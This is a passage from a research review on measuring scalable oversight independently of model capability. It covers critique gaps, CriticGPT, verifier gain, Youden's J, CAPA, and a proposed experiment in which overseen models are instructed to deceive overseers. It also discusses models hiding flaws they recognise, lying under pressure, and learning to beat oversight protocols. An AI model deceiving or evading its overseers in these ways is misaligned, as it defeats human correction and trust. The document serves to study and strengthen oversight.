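If a larger model simply has more knowledge, all three scores should rise. D − C grows only if the model improves faster at recognising flaws than at explaining them. Raw critique scores can't separate these two changes. The comparison is fair because one model learned all the tasks together, so any knowledge of a mistake that it has when answering should also be available when it writes critiques. A positive D − C suggests that the model recognises flaws it doesn't convey, which is a direct problem for an overseer who depends on its critiques.

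Both D and C generally exceeded G, and on summaries these two gaps may have grown slightly with scale. D − C was positive on summaries and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Among four synthetic tasks, D − C was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and reading comprehension. It may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks, but it seemed to grow on reading comprehension. Larger models could therefore write better critiques without any progress on getting models to explain the flaws they recognise.

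The gaps don't remove every effect of capability. If a model answers correctly with probability p, a perfect discriminator choosing between two independent answers raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)

This is 24 points when p is 0.6 but 9 when p is 0.9, so D − G would fall as the model improved, even if its discrimination stayed perfect. Dividing each gap by the largest gain available would correct for this. A negative D − C is also hard to interpret, because C benefits from a reliable check of each critique and D does not. A positive D − C may overstate the model's unspoken knowledge, since a discriminator might recognise a careless writer's style without seeing any particular flaw.

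Because C exceeded G, choosing between answers with the help of critiques beat accepting the model's first answer. On summaries, however, D exceeded C, so the overseer would have done even better by trusting the model's own verdict. Similarly, in a related test on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, choosing by how helpful the model rated its own critiques was less accurate than choosing by its direct estimate of whether each summary was flawed.

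### Flaws found and flaws invented

OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors preferred. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

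Critics that reported more problems found more real bugs, but they also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favors longer critiques, which report more real flaws but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would produce the best training data. Counting only the bugs caught would reward a critic for objecting to everything.

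Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. At the same rate of these errors, the teams of contractors and CriticGPT found more problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. The teams did better mainly because people deleted bad comments, so people may have less to contribute if later critics invent fewer bugs.

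The study also compared critic training with scaling. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, so model size can't explain the difference between them. Larger models also missed fewer inserted bugs, but extrapolating from that trend, matching the effect of critic training would take about 30 times the pretraining compute. That estimate is based on the kind of bugs used in training. On bugs that reviewers had found in ordinary ChatGPT code, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT when it didn't search over several critiques, though its comments were more often correct.

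### Do better problem solvers make better judges?

*RealCritic* (2025) scores a model's critique by whether the solution the model then writes is correct. In one test, every initial solution was wrong, so copying it would have scored zero. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of the solutions on GSM8K, 47.0% on the harder MATH set and 18.7% on the competition problems in OlympiadBench. A model could score well by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem itself, so these scores partly measure problem solving.

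*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) appears to show the opposite. It used GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, as a stand-in for the truth. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, but GPT-5.4 agreed with between 88% and 96% of their critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. This could mean that judging is much easier than solving. But the agreement rate also depends on how many of the reviewed answers were right. If nine in ten were, a critic that approved everything would score 90%. Separate error rates for right and wrong answers would show whether the weak models were detecting mistakes.

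The most useful evidence on this question comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each model solved problems and also judged solutions from itself and others. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges, as the capability objection predicts. Lu and colleagues therefore also calculated a verifier gain:

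gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy

The first term is the accuracy we would get by asking the solver for new solutions until the judge accepted one. A judge that accepts everything has a gain of zero, so a positive gain means that using the judge improves on trusting the solver alone.

More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking their own work. They were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it came from themselves or a closely related model. Reinforcement learning on reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems but reduced their gain from self-checking, perhaps because they already checked their work as they went. Gains were larger when the judge and solver came from different model families, and they shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favor models that make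 mistakes similar to their own.

The gain still depends on the solver. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 60% of the time, about 82% of accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 22 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the gain is only about six points. The published averages also combine results from strong judges paired with weak solvers, where the judge might do even better by answering the question itself, and weak judges paired with strong solvers. Only the
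second pairing resembles scalable oversight.

Gains were larger on math and logic tasks than on knowledge tests such as MMLU and GPQA, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. Oversight researchers have relied heavily on MMLU and GPQA, so their experiments may underestimate how much an overseer could help when a solution is easier to check than to find.

### People working with newer models

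A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that human-AI teams did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. When the AI was better than the person, as scalable oversight assumes, the team usually did worse than the AI alone.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who see an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a milder form of this in fact-checking. Raters who saw the model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the items the model had got wrong. Debate between two model outputs avoided this harm but didn't help on the items the model had got right. Raters may have ignored the debate.

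The raters in that analysis saw only items on which the model's confidence was at most 62%, which makes it easier to do better than always accepting the model's answer. If the model is right on 62% of two-choice items, a person only has to be more than about 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But an overseer who reviews only uncertain items never sees the model's confident mistakes.

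*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also examined 122 low-confidence questions. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Most of the measured improvement therefore came on questions where copying the model would have given the right answer. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect on the questions the model got wrong.

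Recchia and colleagues' experiment shows that changing the protocol can help people catch a model's mistakes without making them more accurate than the model. Participants who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model did better than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73%, slightly below the model's 75%.

Teams did beat the model in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Reviewers checked whether cases that a court can decide because one party failed to respond met a list of legal requirements. Without help, they were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they were more accurate than the assistant on most of them, so they gained more than they would have by copying it. They caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice improved their answers in more cases than they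 wrongly followed it. Checking specific requirements may give reviewers more to work with than a single verdict on an unfamiliar question.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to make acceptance depend on such checks instead of trust. A person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds, so a more capable model can't improve a false claim's odds of passing by being more persuasive. For example, a standard random test exposes a wrong matrix product at least half the time, so the chance that five independent tests all miss the error is at most 1 in 32.

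Few tasks offer checks that good. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem, and 100 such checks would still miss it 37% of the time. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often the person gets a check wrong. Zhang and colleagues haven't measured that error rate in people, because their simulations used a second language model as the checker. On GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the answers the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

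## What would an oversight metric independent of capability look like?

For the Brier score, Ren and colleagues removed most of the link with capability by dropping part of the formula. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a model states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

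Here c is the confidence a model states in its chosen answer, and p is the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. The term containing c is calibration error, which is zero if, for example, a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The other term, refinement, shrinks as p approaches 1, so accurate models do well on it even if they are badly calibrated.

Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24. A second model is right on 90% of questions and always states 99% confidence. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is only about 0.10 because its refinement term is much smaller.

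On MMLU, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across chat models. Calibration error alone, in its square-root form, had a correlation of 20.1%. The figures for image classifiers were 98.5% and 15.2%.

### A similar split for judge accuracy

Judge accuracy also contains a term that depends on how often the overseen model is right. Suppose the model is right on a share q of two-choice questions, and the judge accepts a share h of its right answers and rejects a share w of its wrong ones. Then

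judge accuracy = qh + (1 − q)w = (h + w)/2 + (q − ½)(h − w)

The term (h + w)/2 is the judge's average success on right and wrong answers, and it doesn't contain q. The other term is a bonus for leaning towards acceptance when the model is usually right. A judge who accepts everything gets ½ plus a bonus of q − ½, for a total of q, the model's own accuracy.

In Recchia and colleagues' study, participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right (h) and 38% of the time when it was wrong (w), and the model was right 75% of the time (q). Their accuracy of 71% is therefore the average of h and w, which is 60 points, plus a bonus of 11 points because the model was right more often than wrong. Guessing would have given 50 of those 60 points. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same behavior would have given a bonus of 18 points and an accuracy of 78%.

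Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing AI judges by (h + w)/2, which has the same name as their paper. It ranks judges exactly as Youden's J does, a statistic from medical testing:

J = h − (1 − w)

Youden's J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or how much more often a judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. A judge who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin has a J of zero. Recchia and colleagues' participants had a J of about 0.20.

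The table shows one invented judge, who accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with two overseen models.

| Overseen model's accuracy | Judge accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The judge behaves identically in both rows, yet accuracy rises and macro-F1 falls. Macro-F1 works for comparing protocols within one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, but differences in its value between pairings also reflect how often each strong model was right.

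J also determines how much of a real difference between models appears in a judge's verdicts. If one model is right on 80% of questions and another on 60%, a judge with a J of 0.20 will accept their answers at rates only four percentage points apart. Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices between judges to be used for ranking models. Balanced accuracy picked the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy.

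On questions with more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, which gives a J of 0.16. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

### What J leaves in

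J still partly reflects what the overseer already knew. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered 55% of questions correctly on their own. If they did equally well on the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, their unaided J was 0.10. In that case, questioning the model raised J by another 0.10, and only that increase is due to the protocol.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* controls for the overseer's own ability case by case. It counts following wrong advice as over-reliance only in cases that unassisted reviewers got right, and it credits following correct advice only in cases that they got wrong.

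An overseer can also have a positive J and still be less accurate than the model, as Recchia and colleagues' participants were. A study should therefore report accuracy minus the score from blind trust, alongside the increase in J. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, likewise notes that users who follow a more accurate system will perform better even if they are merely complying with it.

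*Human-AI Complementarity* reports a result that J captures well. When the fact-checking assistant showed raters only its evidence, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items the model had got right. Their accuracy on items the model had got wrong did not change significantly, so J rose by about 0.08 over the baseline. Like the study's other results, this one covers only low-confidence items.

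### Lies and wider gaps

A capable model makes few mistakes for an overseer to catch. If it is right on 97% of 400 questions, it gives only 12 wrong answers, and the estimate of w has a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. A deception condition supplies more wrong answers and also tests how well the overseer resists deliberate lies. ASD makes the same kind of comparison on a log or Brier scale.

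Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures what models believe separately from what they say under pressure to lie. Accuracy was 87.3% correlated with training compute across 27 models, but none of the models in its main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. An oversight experiment can make the same separation by first asking the model for its own answer, so researchers know when it is arguing against what it believes.

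Results also need to cover a range of capability gaps, because a figure for one gap is easy to misread. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between models, summarises Engels and colleagues' findings as success rates below 52% at a gap of 400 Elo points. That figure applies only to debate, where guessing would do almost as well.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a reason to distrust extrapolation from small models. It fixes a safety target and examines how the effort needed to reach it grows with model size N, rather than fixing the method and measuring safety. If total effort is a sum of power laws, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. For example, if effort is 9N^0.5 + N^1.2, it grows roughly as N^0.57 around N = 1 but as N^1.02 around N = 100. A trend fitted to small models would therefore underestimate the effort needed for larger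 ones.

A score is independent of capability if it contains information about oversight that the capability of the two models does not. Such a score can still change as models improve, and some oversight measures get worse. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, its written reasoning, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

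Random scores are uncorrelated with capability, and a metric that removes accuracy can reward randomness. Calibration error has this weakness. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of training reward models to pick the better of two responses. Random guessing had a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the most successful method. A guesser who always states 50% confidence is right half the time and so is almost perfectly calibrated.

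Noise can also hide a real dependence on capability. If only 30% of the variation in a score between models is real and the rest is chance, a true correlation of 0.80 with capability would appear as about 0.44, barely above Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 0.40. Researchers can check for noise by splitting the questions in half and seeing whether both halves rank the models similarly.

A reliable score could still measure something irrelevant, such as a preference for long answers. The score therefore also has to predict another outcome of oversight, such as whether the same overseers catch planted errors in a different task, after researchers control for capability, for instance with partial correlation.

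### Elicitation above the zero-shot baseline

Clymer and colleagues studied what happens when people can check only some of a model's work. Developers might train a reward model on examples that people can judge and hope that it generalises to the rest. The researchers built 69 tests of this, each with a source dataset for training and a different target dataset. Their main measure is

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

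S is accuracy on the target after training on the source. Z is zero-shot accuracy, calculated by choosing the response whose text the model predicted better. T is an estimate of the model's capability, based on the best accuracy achieved by training on examples like the target.

Unlike PGR, differential elicitation subtracts Z, so it compares the trained student with the untrained one. In the earlier invented example, the most capable student scored 88% zero-shot and 74% after training, with a ceiling of 95%. Its PGR is 0.40, but its differential elicitation is −0.15.

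On the final benchmark's 15 tests, the best training method achieved an average differential elicitation of 12%, out of a possible 48%, while ordinary fine-tuning achieved 4%. Both used the same 30-billion-parameter model, so a more capable model can't explain the difference.

The measure subtracts a zero-shot baseline but doesn't correct for guessing, so random guessing scores above zero when the baseline is worse than chance. Many of the tests probe for a specific failure, such as sycophancy or preferring a disobedient response after an offer of $100 to disobey. The zero-shot method was often worse than chance on these tests, so random guessing had a differential elicitation of 0.08, almost as high as the 0.09 for fine-tuning.

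Differential elicitation can also fall because a model improves. Its highest possible value is (T − Z)/T, which is 0.48 on the 15 benchmark tests but 0.07 for the student with a zero-shot score of 88%. Dividing by T − Z instead would fix this maximum at 1, but the score would then be as unstable as PGR when T − Z is small.

Average accuracy on the probing tests did not improve between models with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On other tests, where the target was merely very different from the source, accuracy rose with scale, and faster than the zero-shot baseline. The probing tests are therefore a promising place to look for a property that doesn't improve with scale. However, the evidence covers only four model sizes, and a method that performs close to chance will also look unaffected by scale.

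T is also an imperfect measure of capability. Clymer and colleagues limited the training data to 650 examples because more training could teach the model new skills instead of revealing what it already knew. For some tests, they also removed clues that would have let the model pick the right response without understanding the task.

### Similarity of mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues remove this effect with a measure called CAPA:

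CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. On two-choice questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their CAPA is 0.5. Two models that are each right 60% of the time would have the same CAPA if they agreed on 76%. The full version uses the models' probabilities for each option, so it also distinguishes between different wrong answers.

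CAPA predicts a separate outcome better than the other candidates do after controlling for capability. In 180 weak-to-strong training runs, covering 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, students tended to gain less when they were more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still statistically significant. The runs share only seven models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the published test implies.

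CAPA nevertheless rises with capability. Goel and colleagues showed this by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. A rule against any metric that correlates with capability would reject CAPA, even though CAPA predicts something that accuracy does not.

CAPA can't replace J because it compares two models and doesn't measure the protocol between them. An overseer that shares few mistakes with the model it oversees may still accept a persuasive lie from it. CAPA is more useful as an extra control.

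### Safety headroom closed

The last candidate comes from Anthropic's 2026 work on automated researchers that fix measurable failures such as sycophancy and deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, score a training method by the share of the remaining safety gap that it closes:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

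The score for each failure is the geometric mean of a method's results on several benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 30%, not 50%, and a method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero. A method is also rejected if it significantly lowers the model's results on MMLU, GSM8K or a test of instruction following. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

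Comparing a model with itself removes most of the effect of general capability. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the automated researchers. The methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

However, the capability check rejects only methods that make a model less capable, not those that make it more capable. A method could therefore reduce one of the ten failures, making claims that a source doesn't support, by improving the model's reading comprehension. This effect is probably small here, because each method had about half an hour of training and could not copy a stronger model. A longer training run would also need a check for capability gains.

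Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They describe scalable oversight as a harder problem to supervise and don't claim to have covered it. We could apply their formula to J, using the overseer's unaided J as the starting score. Recchia and colleagues' participants would then have closed about 11% of the headroom. But an overseer who improves from 0.90 to 0.95 would close half of theirs, so a plain difference in J is safer for comparing overseers of different ability.

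### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is this reference's own proposal. It uses six AI overseers and eight overseen models from at least four developers, which makes 48 pairs. The two groups should overlap in capability, so that some overseers are stronger than the models they judge. The task is 400 difficult two-choice questions whose answers a program can check. None of these questions should count towards the capability scores.

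In every run, an overseen model recommends an answer and the overseer accepts or rejects it. In the honest condition, the model recommends the answer it believes. In the deceptive condition, it is told to get the right answer accepted in one run and the wrong answer accepted in another. Researchers also ask the model for its own answer beforehand, which gives the score an overseer would get by trusting it blindly and shows when it knowingly recommends a wrong answer.

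The overseer first judges each possible answer without any argument. It then judges the recommended answers under three protocols:

- The model writes a case for its answer.
- A second copy of the model also writes a case for the other answer, and neither copy sees what the other wrote, as in double consultancy.
- The two copies debate and reply to each other.

Overseers don't take part in the arguments, so all six can read the same transcripts. The full design needs about 29,000 transcripts and 178,000 short verdicts, which is practical with AI overseers. A smaller study could give some of the transcripts to human overseers.

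The main score is the overseer's J in the deceptive condition minus its J without any argument. The standard error of this score is at most about five points for a single pair. Averages over many pairs will be more precise, but their confidence intervals should come from resampling whole models. Researchers should also run dummy overseers that accept everything, toss a coin or ignore the arguments. If any of these scores clearly above or below zero, the metric is faulty.

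To test whether the main score predicts how well overseers detect flaws, the same pairs then judge 200 computer programs under the same protocols. Half contain a planted flaw, and the overseen model defends every program as sound. The outcome is how much more often the overseer rejects flawed programs than sound ones. Pairs whose main score rises more when they switch from a single case to a debate should also improve more at detecting flaws. Both models in a pair stay the same when the protocol changes, which removes most of the effect of capability. Researchers should still control for both models' capability and their CAPA, since capable pairs might benefit more on both tasks.

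Researchers should publish the criteria for success before collecting data. Canale did this for four safety properties and allowed for an inconclusive verdict, which two of them received. The criteria here could be as follows.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the honest condition rises with the overseen model, but the main score stays near zero | The protocol fails, because better models explain the rise |
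| Debate has a positive score, but no higher than two separate cases | Debate fails, although hearing both sides helps |
| The score is positive at small capability gaps and disappears at the largest | The protocol works only between models of similar ability |
| The score predicts nothing about planted flaws after the controls | The metric fails, whatever the protocol scored |
| Debate beats two separate cases, its score holds at the largest gaps, and the score predicts detection of planted flaws | Both the protocol and the metric pass |
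| The confidence intervals include both success and failure | Undetermined |

A protocol that passes should also beat blind trust in the honest condition before anyone uses it in place of the model's own answer. This comparison should use only questions that the model gets wrong often enough to leave room for improvement.

The design's main weakness is that the models lie only because they are instructed to. A second stage could train two of the overseen models with the overseer's acceptance as their reward, then repeat the test. If the main score falls sharply after training, the protocol worked only because the models had not yet learned to beat it.
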